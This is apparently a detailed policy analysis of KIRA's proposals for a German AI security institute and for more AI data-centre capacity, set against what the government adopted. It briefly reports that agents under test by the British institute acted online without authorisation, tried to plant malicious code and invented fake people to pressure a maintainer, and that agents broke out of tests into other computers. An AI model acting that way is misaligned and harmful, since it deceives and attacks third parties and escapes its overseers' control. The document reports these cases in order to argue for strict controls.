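Wählisch warns that a new body could lead to overlapping research, competing assessments and confusion over who has to respond to a threat. Fox and Leicht try to prevent this with a narrow remit, which works well against overlap with the Bundesnetzagentur but less well with the BSI, because much of national security in AI is cybersecurity. The French institute announced in February 2025, which they cite as proof that Germany was falling behind, points to another solution. It brought together four existing organisations, including one with expertise in regulation, without creating a new legal entity.

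Testing itself also carries risks. In July 2026, agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the open internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented fake people to pressure its maintainer. The institute discovered and disclosed the incident itself, but it had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. The kind of start-up culture Fox and Leicht admire therefore needs strict controls, which Wählisch also recommends for Germany.

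### Germany, Italy and the international network

Germany, nine other countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on AI safety research at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, expressing support for AI safety institutes and cooperation between them. To support their call, Fox and Leicht wrote that by March 2025 Germany and Italy were the only signatories outside the international network of these institutes.

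The claim that Germany and Italy were the only Seoul signatories outside the network was correct. The other signatories, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU, all helped found it in November 2024. Kenya joined too, although it had not signed in Seoul. The paper's introduction omits the qualification about signatories and states that only Germany and Italy remain outside, although most of the world's countries do. Australia also joined a year before it announced an institute, so the lack of one does not fully explain Germany's absence.

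Germany now has an institute in its early stages. Joint statements with Britain and France indicate that it is to join the network, and by August 2026 it was in contact with its French and British counterparts. Pralle and colleagues still described membership as an intention and gave no date. Wählisch's September 2026 list of places with an institute does not include Italy. The list covers institutes, not network membership, but it suggests that Italy is now the only Seoul signatory without an institute.

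### Who else wanted an institute

KIRA was not alone in calling for a German AI security institute in March 2025. Fox and Leicht cite a then-recent open letter, written before KIRA published its design, in which well-known German AI researchers also called for one. The researchers observed that a "second wave" of institutes was forming abroad while Germany still lacked a joint, coordinated approach.

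In October 2025 researchers proposed a broader institute. They were probably the researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) whose position Wählisch describes. Their institute would also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement. KIRA and Bitkom would exclude most of these topics. Bitkom argues that other bodies already handle labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics competently.

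The choice of scope affects whom the institute hires. A small team that tests a few leading models needs hackers, biologists and machine learning researchers. A body that examines recruitment software and welfare decisions needs lawyers and social scientists, and it has to look at thousands of products. The narrow version is easier to build, and AI companies are more likely to trust it. But it would not address many of the harms that people in Germany already experience from AI, and would leave those to other authorities.

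Bitkom opposed KIRA's position on the AI Act in 2023, but its paper of June 2026 proposes nearly the same institute as KIRA's, including the federally owned GmbH and the pay exemption. An institute without regulatory powers imposes no duties on Bitkom's members, which makes the agreement less surprising. Bitkom does not mention KIRA, and both organisations took the British institute as their model.

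More industry support came after the government had made its decision. The KI Bundesverband, the German AI association, registered its demand for an institute on 29 June 2026 in Lobbyregister's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026). It wants the country to be ready for AI-supported cyberattacks, with German and European systems to detect, analyse and repel them. That is closer to practical defence than to the research institute KIRA has in mind. On 5 August, OpenAI registered its support in Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026) and offered its experience from other countries. OpenAI has an interest in how the institute works because its models would be among those tested.

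### What the government has decided

The National Security Council, a committee of ministers chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided on 8 June 2026 to establish the institute. This was more than two years after the Seoul statement and almost fifteen months after KIRA's paper. The AI model Mythos was in the news at the time, and digital minister Karsten Wildberger promised "world-class experts" who would quickly test such models and advise the government. He named the British institute as an example.

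The institute opened in Berlin on 31 August under the name AISI Deutschland. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the initials SI stand for "Security and Safety Institute". For now it is a virtual institution that uses the staff and structures of the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. The interior and digital ministries jointly lead the project. BSI president Claudia Plattner called the founding a milestone.

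The government has adopted KIRA's central idea but not, so far, its organisational design.

| | KIRA's proposal | Government position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role | research and advice, no regulation | research and advice, no regulation |
| Subject | threats to national security | risks and opportunities of advanced AI, including safety faults |
| Organisation | separate company owned by the federal government | virtual body formed from the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur |
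| Permanent legal form | GmbH | undecided |
| Money | about €60 million a year | no concrete long-term plan |

The role of the Bundesnetzagentur departs furthest from the proposal. Fox and Leicht wanted the institute clearly separated from the market supervisor, but the government has made that supervisor, the Bundesnetzagentur, one of the two agencies at the institute's core. The other, the BSI, handles protection against attacks and misuse, while the Bundesnetzagentur handles safety. dpa-AFX gives the examples of a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour. Such faults matter, but they concern product safety and have little to do with national security.

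The two halves may also be hard to separate. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers has both malfunctioned and carried out a cyberattack. OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported such cases that summer.

The government describes the present structure as a first phase and plans to expand the institute's subjects and capacity in a second. The government's institute will also share findings with business and civil society, whereas KIRA's would have advised only the federal government. Thomas Jarzombek, who attacked the AI Act in 2023 as an opposition politician, is now parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry. In a Bundestag debate on 25 September, he said that the institute should not be a classic authority, which is also KIRA's view. But he also spoke of building a team that could help and fend off attacks, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte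 im Bundestag*. Neither KIRA nor Bitkom proposed such an operational role. At the time of the debate, the government had not chosen a head for the institute.

The institute's permanent location is also undecided. Saarland campaigned for Saarbrücken, where the DFKI and a large cybersecurity research centre are based, and offered to pay the rent for a time. Bavaria wanted the institute in Munich, and members of the Bundestag proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin for the second phase too, because staff who advise ministers at short notice, sometimes on classified matters, should be close to them. KIRA's paper took no position on the location.

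On 27 October 2026, the Bundestag's news service reported in *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* that the government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff and funding, and wanted to proceed step by step. Outsiders can learn little about the funding from the 2027 federal budget, which parliament was debating in November. Only three of more than 80 items in the digital ministry's section clearly concern AI, according to *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, an article on the German digital policy site Netzpolitik. Money for the institute could be part of a larger item.

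The delay creates practical problems. Pralle and colleagues point out that a developer will hesitate to hand over an unreleased model while the institute's remit might still expand towards regulation. The government's statement that the institute will not regulate helps, but the developer would still be dealing with staff from two authorities that do. A technical director of the standing Bitkom hopes for would also want to know the institute's budget and legal form before taking the job.

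### KIRA's contacts with federal politics

There is little public record of KIRA's access to the federal government and the Bundestag. KIRA reports in the Lobbyregister that it sent the paper on the institute to four bodies in the outgoing government: the Chancellery, the Foreign Office, the economics ministry and the ministry then responsible for digital affairs and transport. The paper did not go to the interior ministry, which now shares responsibility for the institute, or to the present digital ministry, which did not yet exist.

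The paper appeared as an opinion piece in Tagesspiegel Background on the day KIRA sent it to the ministries. KIRA does not report in the register whether anyone replied. Its only other registered submission, a September 2025 study of computing capacity, went to a wider group that included members of the Bundestag.

These two documents were probably only part of KIRA's contact with policymakers. KIRA declared 2.25 full-time equivalents for lobbying in 2025, a lot of working time for one short essay and one study, even including the research. Some of that time may have gone into conversations with officials, members of parliament and their staff. Leicht had previously worked for a member of the Bundestag.

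The register cannot settle this, because organisations do not have to list individual meetings or phone calls there. It also does not record who spoke at committee hearings or whose work the government cited in Bundestag papers, and KIRA's entry gives no dates or participants for its workshops.

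## The study of Germany's need for AI data centres, 2025–2026

KIRA bases its demand for more computing capacity on one study, *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, in which Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025) estimate how many AI chips Germany will need by the end of 2028 and recommend ways for the government to speed up data-centre construction. They sent the study on 21 September 2025 to the digital ministry, which was consulting the public on a national data-centre strategy. In October KIRA published a revised edition (Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera, 2025).

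According to Lobbyregister's *Ausbau von KI-Rechenkapazität* (2026), the other recipients were Bundestag groups and members, the Chancellery, the Foreign Office, and the ministries for research, the environment and economic affairs. KIRA declared the project on 13 February 2026. It attached the October edition to the entry but gave the September date as the date of sending.

Monika Schnitzer is an economics professor at LMU Munich and chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the federal government on economic policy. She signed the study with her university affiliation, so it is not a Council position. Neither edition lists which author did which part. Her name probably helped KIRA, a small think tank, get a hearing in the economic ministries.

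### From gigawatts to chips

AI data centres are used for training, which sets a model's parameters from data, and inference, which is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Fox and colleagues measure capacity for both in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The newer B200 performs 4,500 trillion simple operations a second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as 2.27 H100 equivalents. By their figures, the world has about 10 million H100 equivalents, and Germany has less than 2 per cent of them.

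They offer the government three strategies for the end of 2028.

| | Low ambition | Medium ambition | High ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI in key sectors | AI throughout business and administration | the same, plus Germany's own frontier models |
| H100 equivalents | 850,000 | 3.4 million | 6 million |
| Electrical power | 0.8 GW | 3.4 GW | 5.9 GW |
| Share of world capacity | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
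| Public money | low tens of billions of euros | mid tens of billions | low hundreds of billions |

The low and medium figures come from one estimate of total German demand. The starting point is 1.6 GW, which the consultancy Deloitte gives as the 2025 capacity of German data centres that could in principle host AI. Fox and colleagues let this grow by 27 per cent a year, the middle scenario of a model that McKinsey built for the British science ministry. Deloitte had arrived at a similar rate for Germany, 24.5 per cent. Four years of growth give

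1.6 GW × 1.27^4 ≈ 4.2 GW

To turn this into chips, they need the power that each chip uses together with its share of the other equipment. A B200 draws up to 1,000 watts. They multiply by 2.03 for other hardware, such as processors and network equipment, and by 1.1 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 2,233 watts per chip. Then

4.2 GW ÷ 2,233 W ≈ 1.9 million B200 chips ≈ 4.3 million H100 equivalents

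Under the low strategy Germany would meet 20 per cent of this demand at home, or about 850,000 H100 equivalents. Under the medium strategy it would meet 80 per cent, or 3.4 million. Companies would rent the rest from data centres abroad, if other countries had capacity to spare.

The high figure is calculated separately, although the description of the strategy suggests that it builds on the medium one. It is based on training a single frontier model, a general-purpose model that can compete with the world's best. The study assumes that the computing used to train such models will keep growing by a factor of 3.5 to 4 a year, so that a training run at the end of 2028 will need 1.5 to 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP, at least 1,500 times the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

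An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision used for training, but in practice achieves about 40 per cent of that. It therefore completes roughly 8.8 × 10^21 operations in a 258-day training run. Dividing the total number of operations in the run by this figure gives 1.7 to 2.6 million chips.

The developer also needs chips to run the model for its customers. Fox and colleagues assume that inference makes up 15, 25 or 50 per cent of all computation, and that chips achieve only 15 per cent of their theoretical speed during inference. The total is then between 2.5 and 9.5 million H100 equivalents, with a midpoint of six million.

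### Which assumptions drive the result

The estimate depends most on its starting value, Deloitte's figure of 1.6 GW. That figure covers data centres built in a way that would suit AI, many of which now do other work. By the study's formula, 1.6 GW would power about a million H100 chips, but Germany has less than 2 per cent of world capacity, which means fewer than 200,000. The estimate therefore treats space that could house AI chips as existing demand for them.

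The Borderstep Institute, which studies the data-centre industry for Bitkom, estimates that German data centres actually use just under 500 MW of capacity for AI and scientific supercomputing. Starting the calculation from that figure gives very different results.

| Assumption | Total demand, H100 equivalents | 20% at home | 80% at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 4.3 million | 850,000 | 3.4 million |
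| Three years of growth instead of four | 3.3 million | 670,000 | 2.7 million |
| Half the demand | 2.15 million | 425,000 | 1.7 million |
| Start from 500 MW instead of 1.6 GW | 1.3 million | 265,000 | 1.1 million |

Counting four years of growth to 2028 is right if the 1.6 GW describes the beginning of 2025, but three is right if it describes the end. Deloitte's forecast of 4.8 GW for 2030 implies five years of growth from 2025, and at the same growth rate demand would be about 3.1 GW in 2028. KIRA's figure is more than a third higher, mostly because it includes an additional year of growth.

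Fox and colleagues chose the shares of 20 and 80 per cent to describe different degrees of independence and did not derive them from the needs of hospitals, factories or ministries. Meeting half of the demand domestically would require about 2.1 million H100 equivalents.

Halving general demand would not change the 6 million for the high strategy, because the study calculates that figure from the training run. The figure depends mainly on the share of inference. With the middle assumption of 25 per cent, the total would be 3.3 to 4.9 million, with a midpoint of 4.1 million. The study instead uses the midpoint of the whole range, which is higher because it includes the 50 per cent case.

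The study acknowledges much of this uncertainty. McKinsey's model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check all of its details, and the study concedes that growth in training could slow considerably. But it does not calculate a case with lower general demand, and its summary gives only the three final figures.

### What companies had announced

If companies and research centres complete every known project, Fox and colleagues expect Germany to have at most 225,000 H100 equivalents within two to three years. In the chapter on recommendations, they give a range of 175,000 to 250,000 within three years. They don't reconcile the two estimates.

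Their list of German systems helps to explain the range. The machines for which they state or estimate a size add up to about 204,000 H100 equivalents. The total falls to about 178,000 if Deutsche Telekom's planned Industrial Cloud becomes part of a larger project, which they consider possible. Several planned machines of unknown size could raise it.

Roughly half of the total is a single project, an "AI gigafactory". The EU wants to support up to five of these data centres, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and the German government wants at least one. The application process had not formally begun when the study appeared. Public money would cover up to 35 per cent of construction costs, and private companies would pay the rest, as well as all the running costs.

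Fox and colleagues count the gigafactory's 100,000 chips as 100,000 H100 equivalents. Elsewhere they assume that new German data centres will mainly use B200 chips, and 100,000 B200s would count as 227,000 H100 equivalents. That would raise Germany's announced capacity to about 330,000, still well short of the 850,000 for the low strategy.

The list may also miss existing capacity. All six operating German systems on it are research supercomputers and together provide about 27,000 H100 equivalents. Borderstep's 500 MW could power some 320,000 H100 chips, though part of it surely runs older or different hardware.

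The international comparison still holds after these corrections. Germany's largest computer, Jupiter in Jülich, has about 24,000 H100 equivalents, compared with some 275,000 in xAI's Colossus. Developers have announced a site in Abu Dhabi with 20 million and one in South Korea with 5 million. Many such sites may never be built, and the study cautions that its data partly come from unofficial reports. Even so, a tenth of the planned South Korean capacity would exceed the total on the German list.

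### Is one gigafactory enough for now?

Julia Hess, of the Berlin think tank interface, had argued for restraint in May 2025, before KIRA's study appeared, in a guest article for the Süddeutsche Zeitung's policy briefing. The article's title translates as "One gigafactory is enough for now". KIRA's study cites her estimate of €6 to 8 billion per gigafactory, which she considered more realistic than the EU's €3 to 5 billion.

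Bitkom's industry data give some support to a cautious approach. Borderstep expects German data centres to reach 5 GW by 2030, with about 2 GW suitable for AI and supercomputing. KIRA's medium strategy would require 3.4 GW for AI by 2028. Borderstep forecasts what the industry will build, while KIRA estimates what the country will need. But if demand were as large as KIRA believes, investors would have a reason to build more than Borderstep expects.

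Fox and colleagues argue that companies have too little incentive to build data centres, because the infrastructure is expensive and the technology and its regulation are uncertain. Construction also takes years, so a government that waits for proof of demand will be late. They think the risk of overbuilding is low, even if Germany greatly speeds up construction.

The study also discusses whether better software could make so many chips unnecessary. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported in late 2024 that the final training run of its model V3 cost only $5.6 million. The study points out that this figure leaves out much of the development cost, and that researchers already knew that a given level of performance becomes cheaper within months. Companies with more chips can use the same improvements to train better models, and a country that trains no models still needs chips to run them.

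This answers the claim that chips will become unimportant well, but it doesn't establish how many Germany needs. By the study's figures, chips become about 35 per cent more efficient every year, so a chip bought three years later would be almost two and a half times as efficient. Sites and grid connections don't age in this way, so a government could secure several sites now and let companies order the chips as customers appear. That would meet part of Hess's concern without losing the years that permits take.

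The study argues more broadly that the strategies carry unequal risks. It compares them in three futures, in which AI changes the world as much as the internet, the Industrial Revolution or the invention of farming did. The high strategy brings growth and independence in all three, though possibly at a high opportunity cost if AI only matches the internet. The low strategy leaves Germany dependent on foreign technology leaders in the two futures with greater change.

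The comparison leaves out a future in which AI earns much less than investors hope. According to the study, AI progress may plateau, but better use of existing models could still make AI as important as the internet. The study also gives no probabilities for the three futures. A finance minister who has to find more than €100 billion would want to know how likely the second and third are.

### The six recommendations

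Fox and colleagues say the government should first decide how much capacity it wants by the end of the parliamentary term and whether to favour training or inference. They say partnerships with private companies would limit the companies' financial risk. Whatever the government decides, they want at least 200,000 H100 equivalents in "sovereign" data centres by 2028.

The study defines a data centre as sovereign if it is in Germany or elsewhere in the EU and a German or European body operates it. A Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt would not qualify, but a German-operated one using Nvidia chips would. The study considers competitive chips made entirely in Europe unrealistic for the next few years. The sovereign minimum is intended for uses such as power grids and confidential business data, where a foreign government or company must not be able to cut off access. The figure of 200,000 does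 not come from a calculation, and the study acknowledges that the exact need is hard to determine. Meeting it would nevertheless require European bodies to operate nearly all the German capacity the study lists.

The study's second recommendation is central coordination, for example by an AI infrastructure board in the Chancellery. The German AI Association and Bitkom had already proposed such a board. The study's model is the Chancellery's coordination of the construction of liquefied natural gas terminals during the 2022 energy crisis. The study also calls on the Chancellery to make sure that European operators can keep buying American chips.

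The third is cheap and reliable electricity. Data centres would receive compensation for part of the carbon costs in the power price, as the coalition parties had promised, and pay a reduced industrial tariff, as the internet industry association eco had demanded. The high strategy's 5.9 GW would use about 52 terawatt-hours a year at full load, compared with about 21 terawatt-hours for all German data centres in 2025, which was 4 per cent of the country's electricity. The study suggests placing some of the capacity in EU countries with more or cheaper energy.

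To shorten planning, the study proposes "special compute zones", an idea taken from think tanks in Britain, Brussels and the United States. The federal government, states and municipalities would choose suitable land, such as a closed factory with a strong grid connection. A company that wanted to build there would apply to a single authority. If the authority raised no reasoned objection within three to six months, the project would count as approved. The September edition gave three months as its example.

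Permits in Germany often take two years or more, while some in Denmark take a few months. Deemed approval, under which a permit counts as granted if the authority misses its deadline, makes delay a problem for the authority instead of the applicant. But an understaffed office may then let a bad project through, or object to a good one to gain time. Data centres with a permit still need a grid connection. The study uses International Energy Agency figures, according to which this can take up to seven years in Germany and one to three in the United States. It therefore recommends priority for strategically important data centres, and faster connections for operators that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

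The fifth recommendation is to protect models from theft, because the authors fear that stolen models could be used for military purposes. On the five-level security scale of the American research organisation RAND, they want level 4 for data centres that run frontier models or serve critical infrastructure, and level 5 in highly sensitive cases. Level 4 is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 even those to which a leading state gives top priority. The EU Code of Practice sets a lower minimum, protection against ten professionals with €1 million, which roughly matches RAND's level 3.

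The study acknowledges that no data centre in the world meets security level 4 or 5, and RAND expects effective protection against states to take several years. That timeline is hard to reconcile with adding millions of new chips by 2028. The October edition asks only that data centres reach these levels in the foreseeable future, and adds a proposal for public funding of research and pilot projects. The study warns that if Germany neglects security, other countries might forbid their companies to run frontier models there.

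The last recommendation is to create customers for the new capacity. Pension funds should be able to invest more easily in start-ups, skilled foreigners should get visas faster, and the state could guarantee to buy some of the computing power. The study also recommends that Germany implement the AI Act with little bureaucracy so that more companies adopt AI. This fits KIRA's earlier position fairly well, because KIRA had wanted the Act's duties to fall on model providers and not only on the businesses that use the models.

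### Why a think tank on AI risk wants more data centres

The study's reasons are mostly about power and dependence. A country that can get AI only from foreign companies has a weak bargaining position, may have to hand over sensitive data, and cannot check the security of the computers its hospitals rely on. Germany could develop its own frontier models according to "eigener Sicherheits- und Wertmaßstäbe" (its own standards of safety and values). KIRA had also warned of dependence on other governments when it argued for a security institute.

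The low and medium strategies are fairly easy to reconcile with a concern about AI risk. They would mainly allow German companies and authorities to run existing models and train specialised ones for particular industries, and neither would add a competitor at the frontier.

The high strategy would add another frontier AI developer. Fox and colleagues write that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern machine learning, think AI could match human intelligence before 2030. They also mention that such an AI might improve itself until it surpassed people in every respect. The study treats this prospect as a reason to build data centres, whereas the International AI Safety Report, which Fox and Privitera helped to write, treats it as a reason to worry about losing control. The study does not examine whether another frontier developer would increase that danger or put pressure on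 its rivals to test less.

The study combines the high strategy with a "whatever it takes" mentality and "warp speed", and proposes no limit on training if safety research falls behind. This weakens the case for joining the race on the grounds that it will happen anyway and a careful participant is better than none. The AI Act would still oblige a German developer to evaluate its model and reduce systemic risks. The study also suggests a joint project with France, Britain or other countries to share the cost, and this would at least avoid several national competitors.

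### What the government adopted

On 18 March 2026 the federal government adopted its data-centre strategy, *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Its goals are to at least double Germany's data-centre capacity by 2030 and at least quadruple the part used for AI and supercomputing. The strategy cites KIRA's study in two passages.

The government takes Borderstep's 500 MW as the current AI capacity. It mentions Deloitte's 1.6 GW only as the starting point of Deloitte's demand forecast and, in a footnote, as an alternative estimate. Quadrupling 500 MW gives 2 GW, which Borderstep expects the industry to reach by 2030 anyway. At a steady rate of growth, Germany would have about 1.15 GW at the end of 2028, which is more than it would have under KIRA's low strategy and about a third of what it would have under the medium one.

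In one of the two passages, the government misreads the study, writing that KIRA expects AI data centres to grow to between 0.8 and 5.9 GW by 2028, depending on the level of ambition. KIRA had calculated this range as the capacity the different strategies would require, and expected far less from the projects then known. In the other passage, the government reports KIRA's estimate of 4.2 GW next to Deloitte's forecast and remarks that such studies do not explain their assumptions in detail. This criticism is harsh, because KIRA's appendix allows readers to repeat the calculation. The government concludes only that Germany needs much more capacity, and adds that future demand for large AI computers remains unclear.

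The individual measures overlap with KIRA's, but most are weaker. The middle column lists others whom KIRA cites as having made or supported the same proposal.

| KIRA's recommendation | Also proposed by | Government strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Set a target for 2028, divided between training and inference | – | fourfold AI capacity by 2030, undivided |
| Build a gigafactory | coalition agreement | support for at least one |
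| 200,000 sovereign H100 equivalents | – | more sovereign capacity, no figure in the targets |
| Secure the supply of American chips | – | European chips for part of the gigafactories |
| Compensation for carbon costs in the power price | coalition agreement | lobbying the European Commission to allow it |
| Reduced industrial power tariff | eco | not among the measures on power prices |
| Special zones with deemed approval | think tanks abroad | a plan for preferred sites, without deemed approval |
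| Simpler planning law | report for the former economics ministry | a review of existing law with operators |
| Faster connections for flexible users | researchers at Duke University | model contracts for flexible connections |
| RAND security levels 4 and 5 | RAND, as a standard | research and work on international standards |

None of the measures for energy and sites gives the Chancellery the leading role in coordination that KIRA, Bitkom and the German AI Association wanted. States and municipalities control much of planning law, so the government mostly promises to consult them, collect good examples and write guidance. It is considering changing how business tax is distributed to give municipalities more revenue from data centres, an incentive KIRA had not proposed.

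The passage on security matches the study most closely. KIRA had asked that the BSI and research institutes take an active part internationally in drafting, implementing and testing security standards. The Bundesregierung welcomes this in almost the same German words and also adopts KIRA's aim of making Germany a pioneer in secure AI data centres. Officials may well have drawn on the study here, but they left out the two RAND levels, which were the demanding part, and welcoming the work does not commit anyone to it.

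The government pays much more attention to the environment than KIRA's study does. German law already requires data-centre operators to match half of their electricity use with renewable power, and all of it from 2027. The government's strategy contains measures on waste heat, efficiency and cooling water. KIRA's study calls for government support for data centres with their own power stations but does not specify the fuel. The government wants to encourage operators to generate renewable power and notes that some companies would prefer fossil fuels.

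Some changes were already in force when the government adopted the strategy. In 2025 parliament created a legal basis for flexible grid connections, which let a data centre start operating before the grid can supply its full demand. At the end of that year the government amended the rules on grid access to stop other applicants from blocking connections for years. Large battery projects alone had applied for more than 100 GW. Companies could also write off new equipment faster, at up to 30 per cent a year, if they bought it between July 2025 and the end of 2027.

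Most of the rest were announcements. The government promised proposals for allocating grid connections and planned to amend the energy efficiency law in 2026. It expected the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, to choose the gigafactories that summer, and wanted a German private operator to lead the consortium for one of them. It also committed to publishing an updated list of measures every year.
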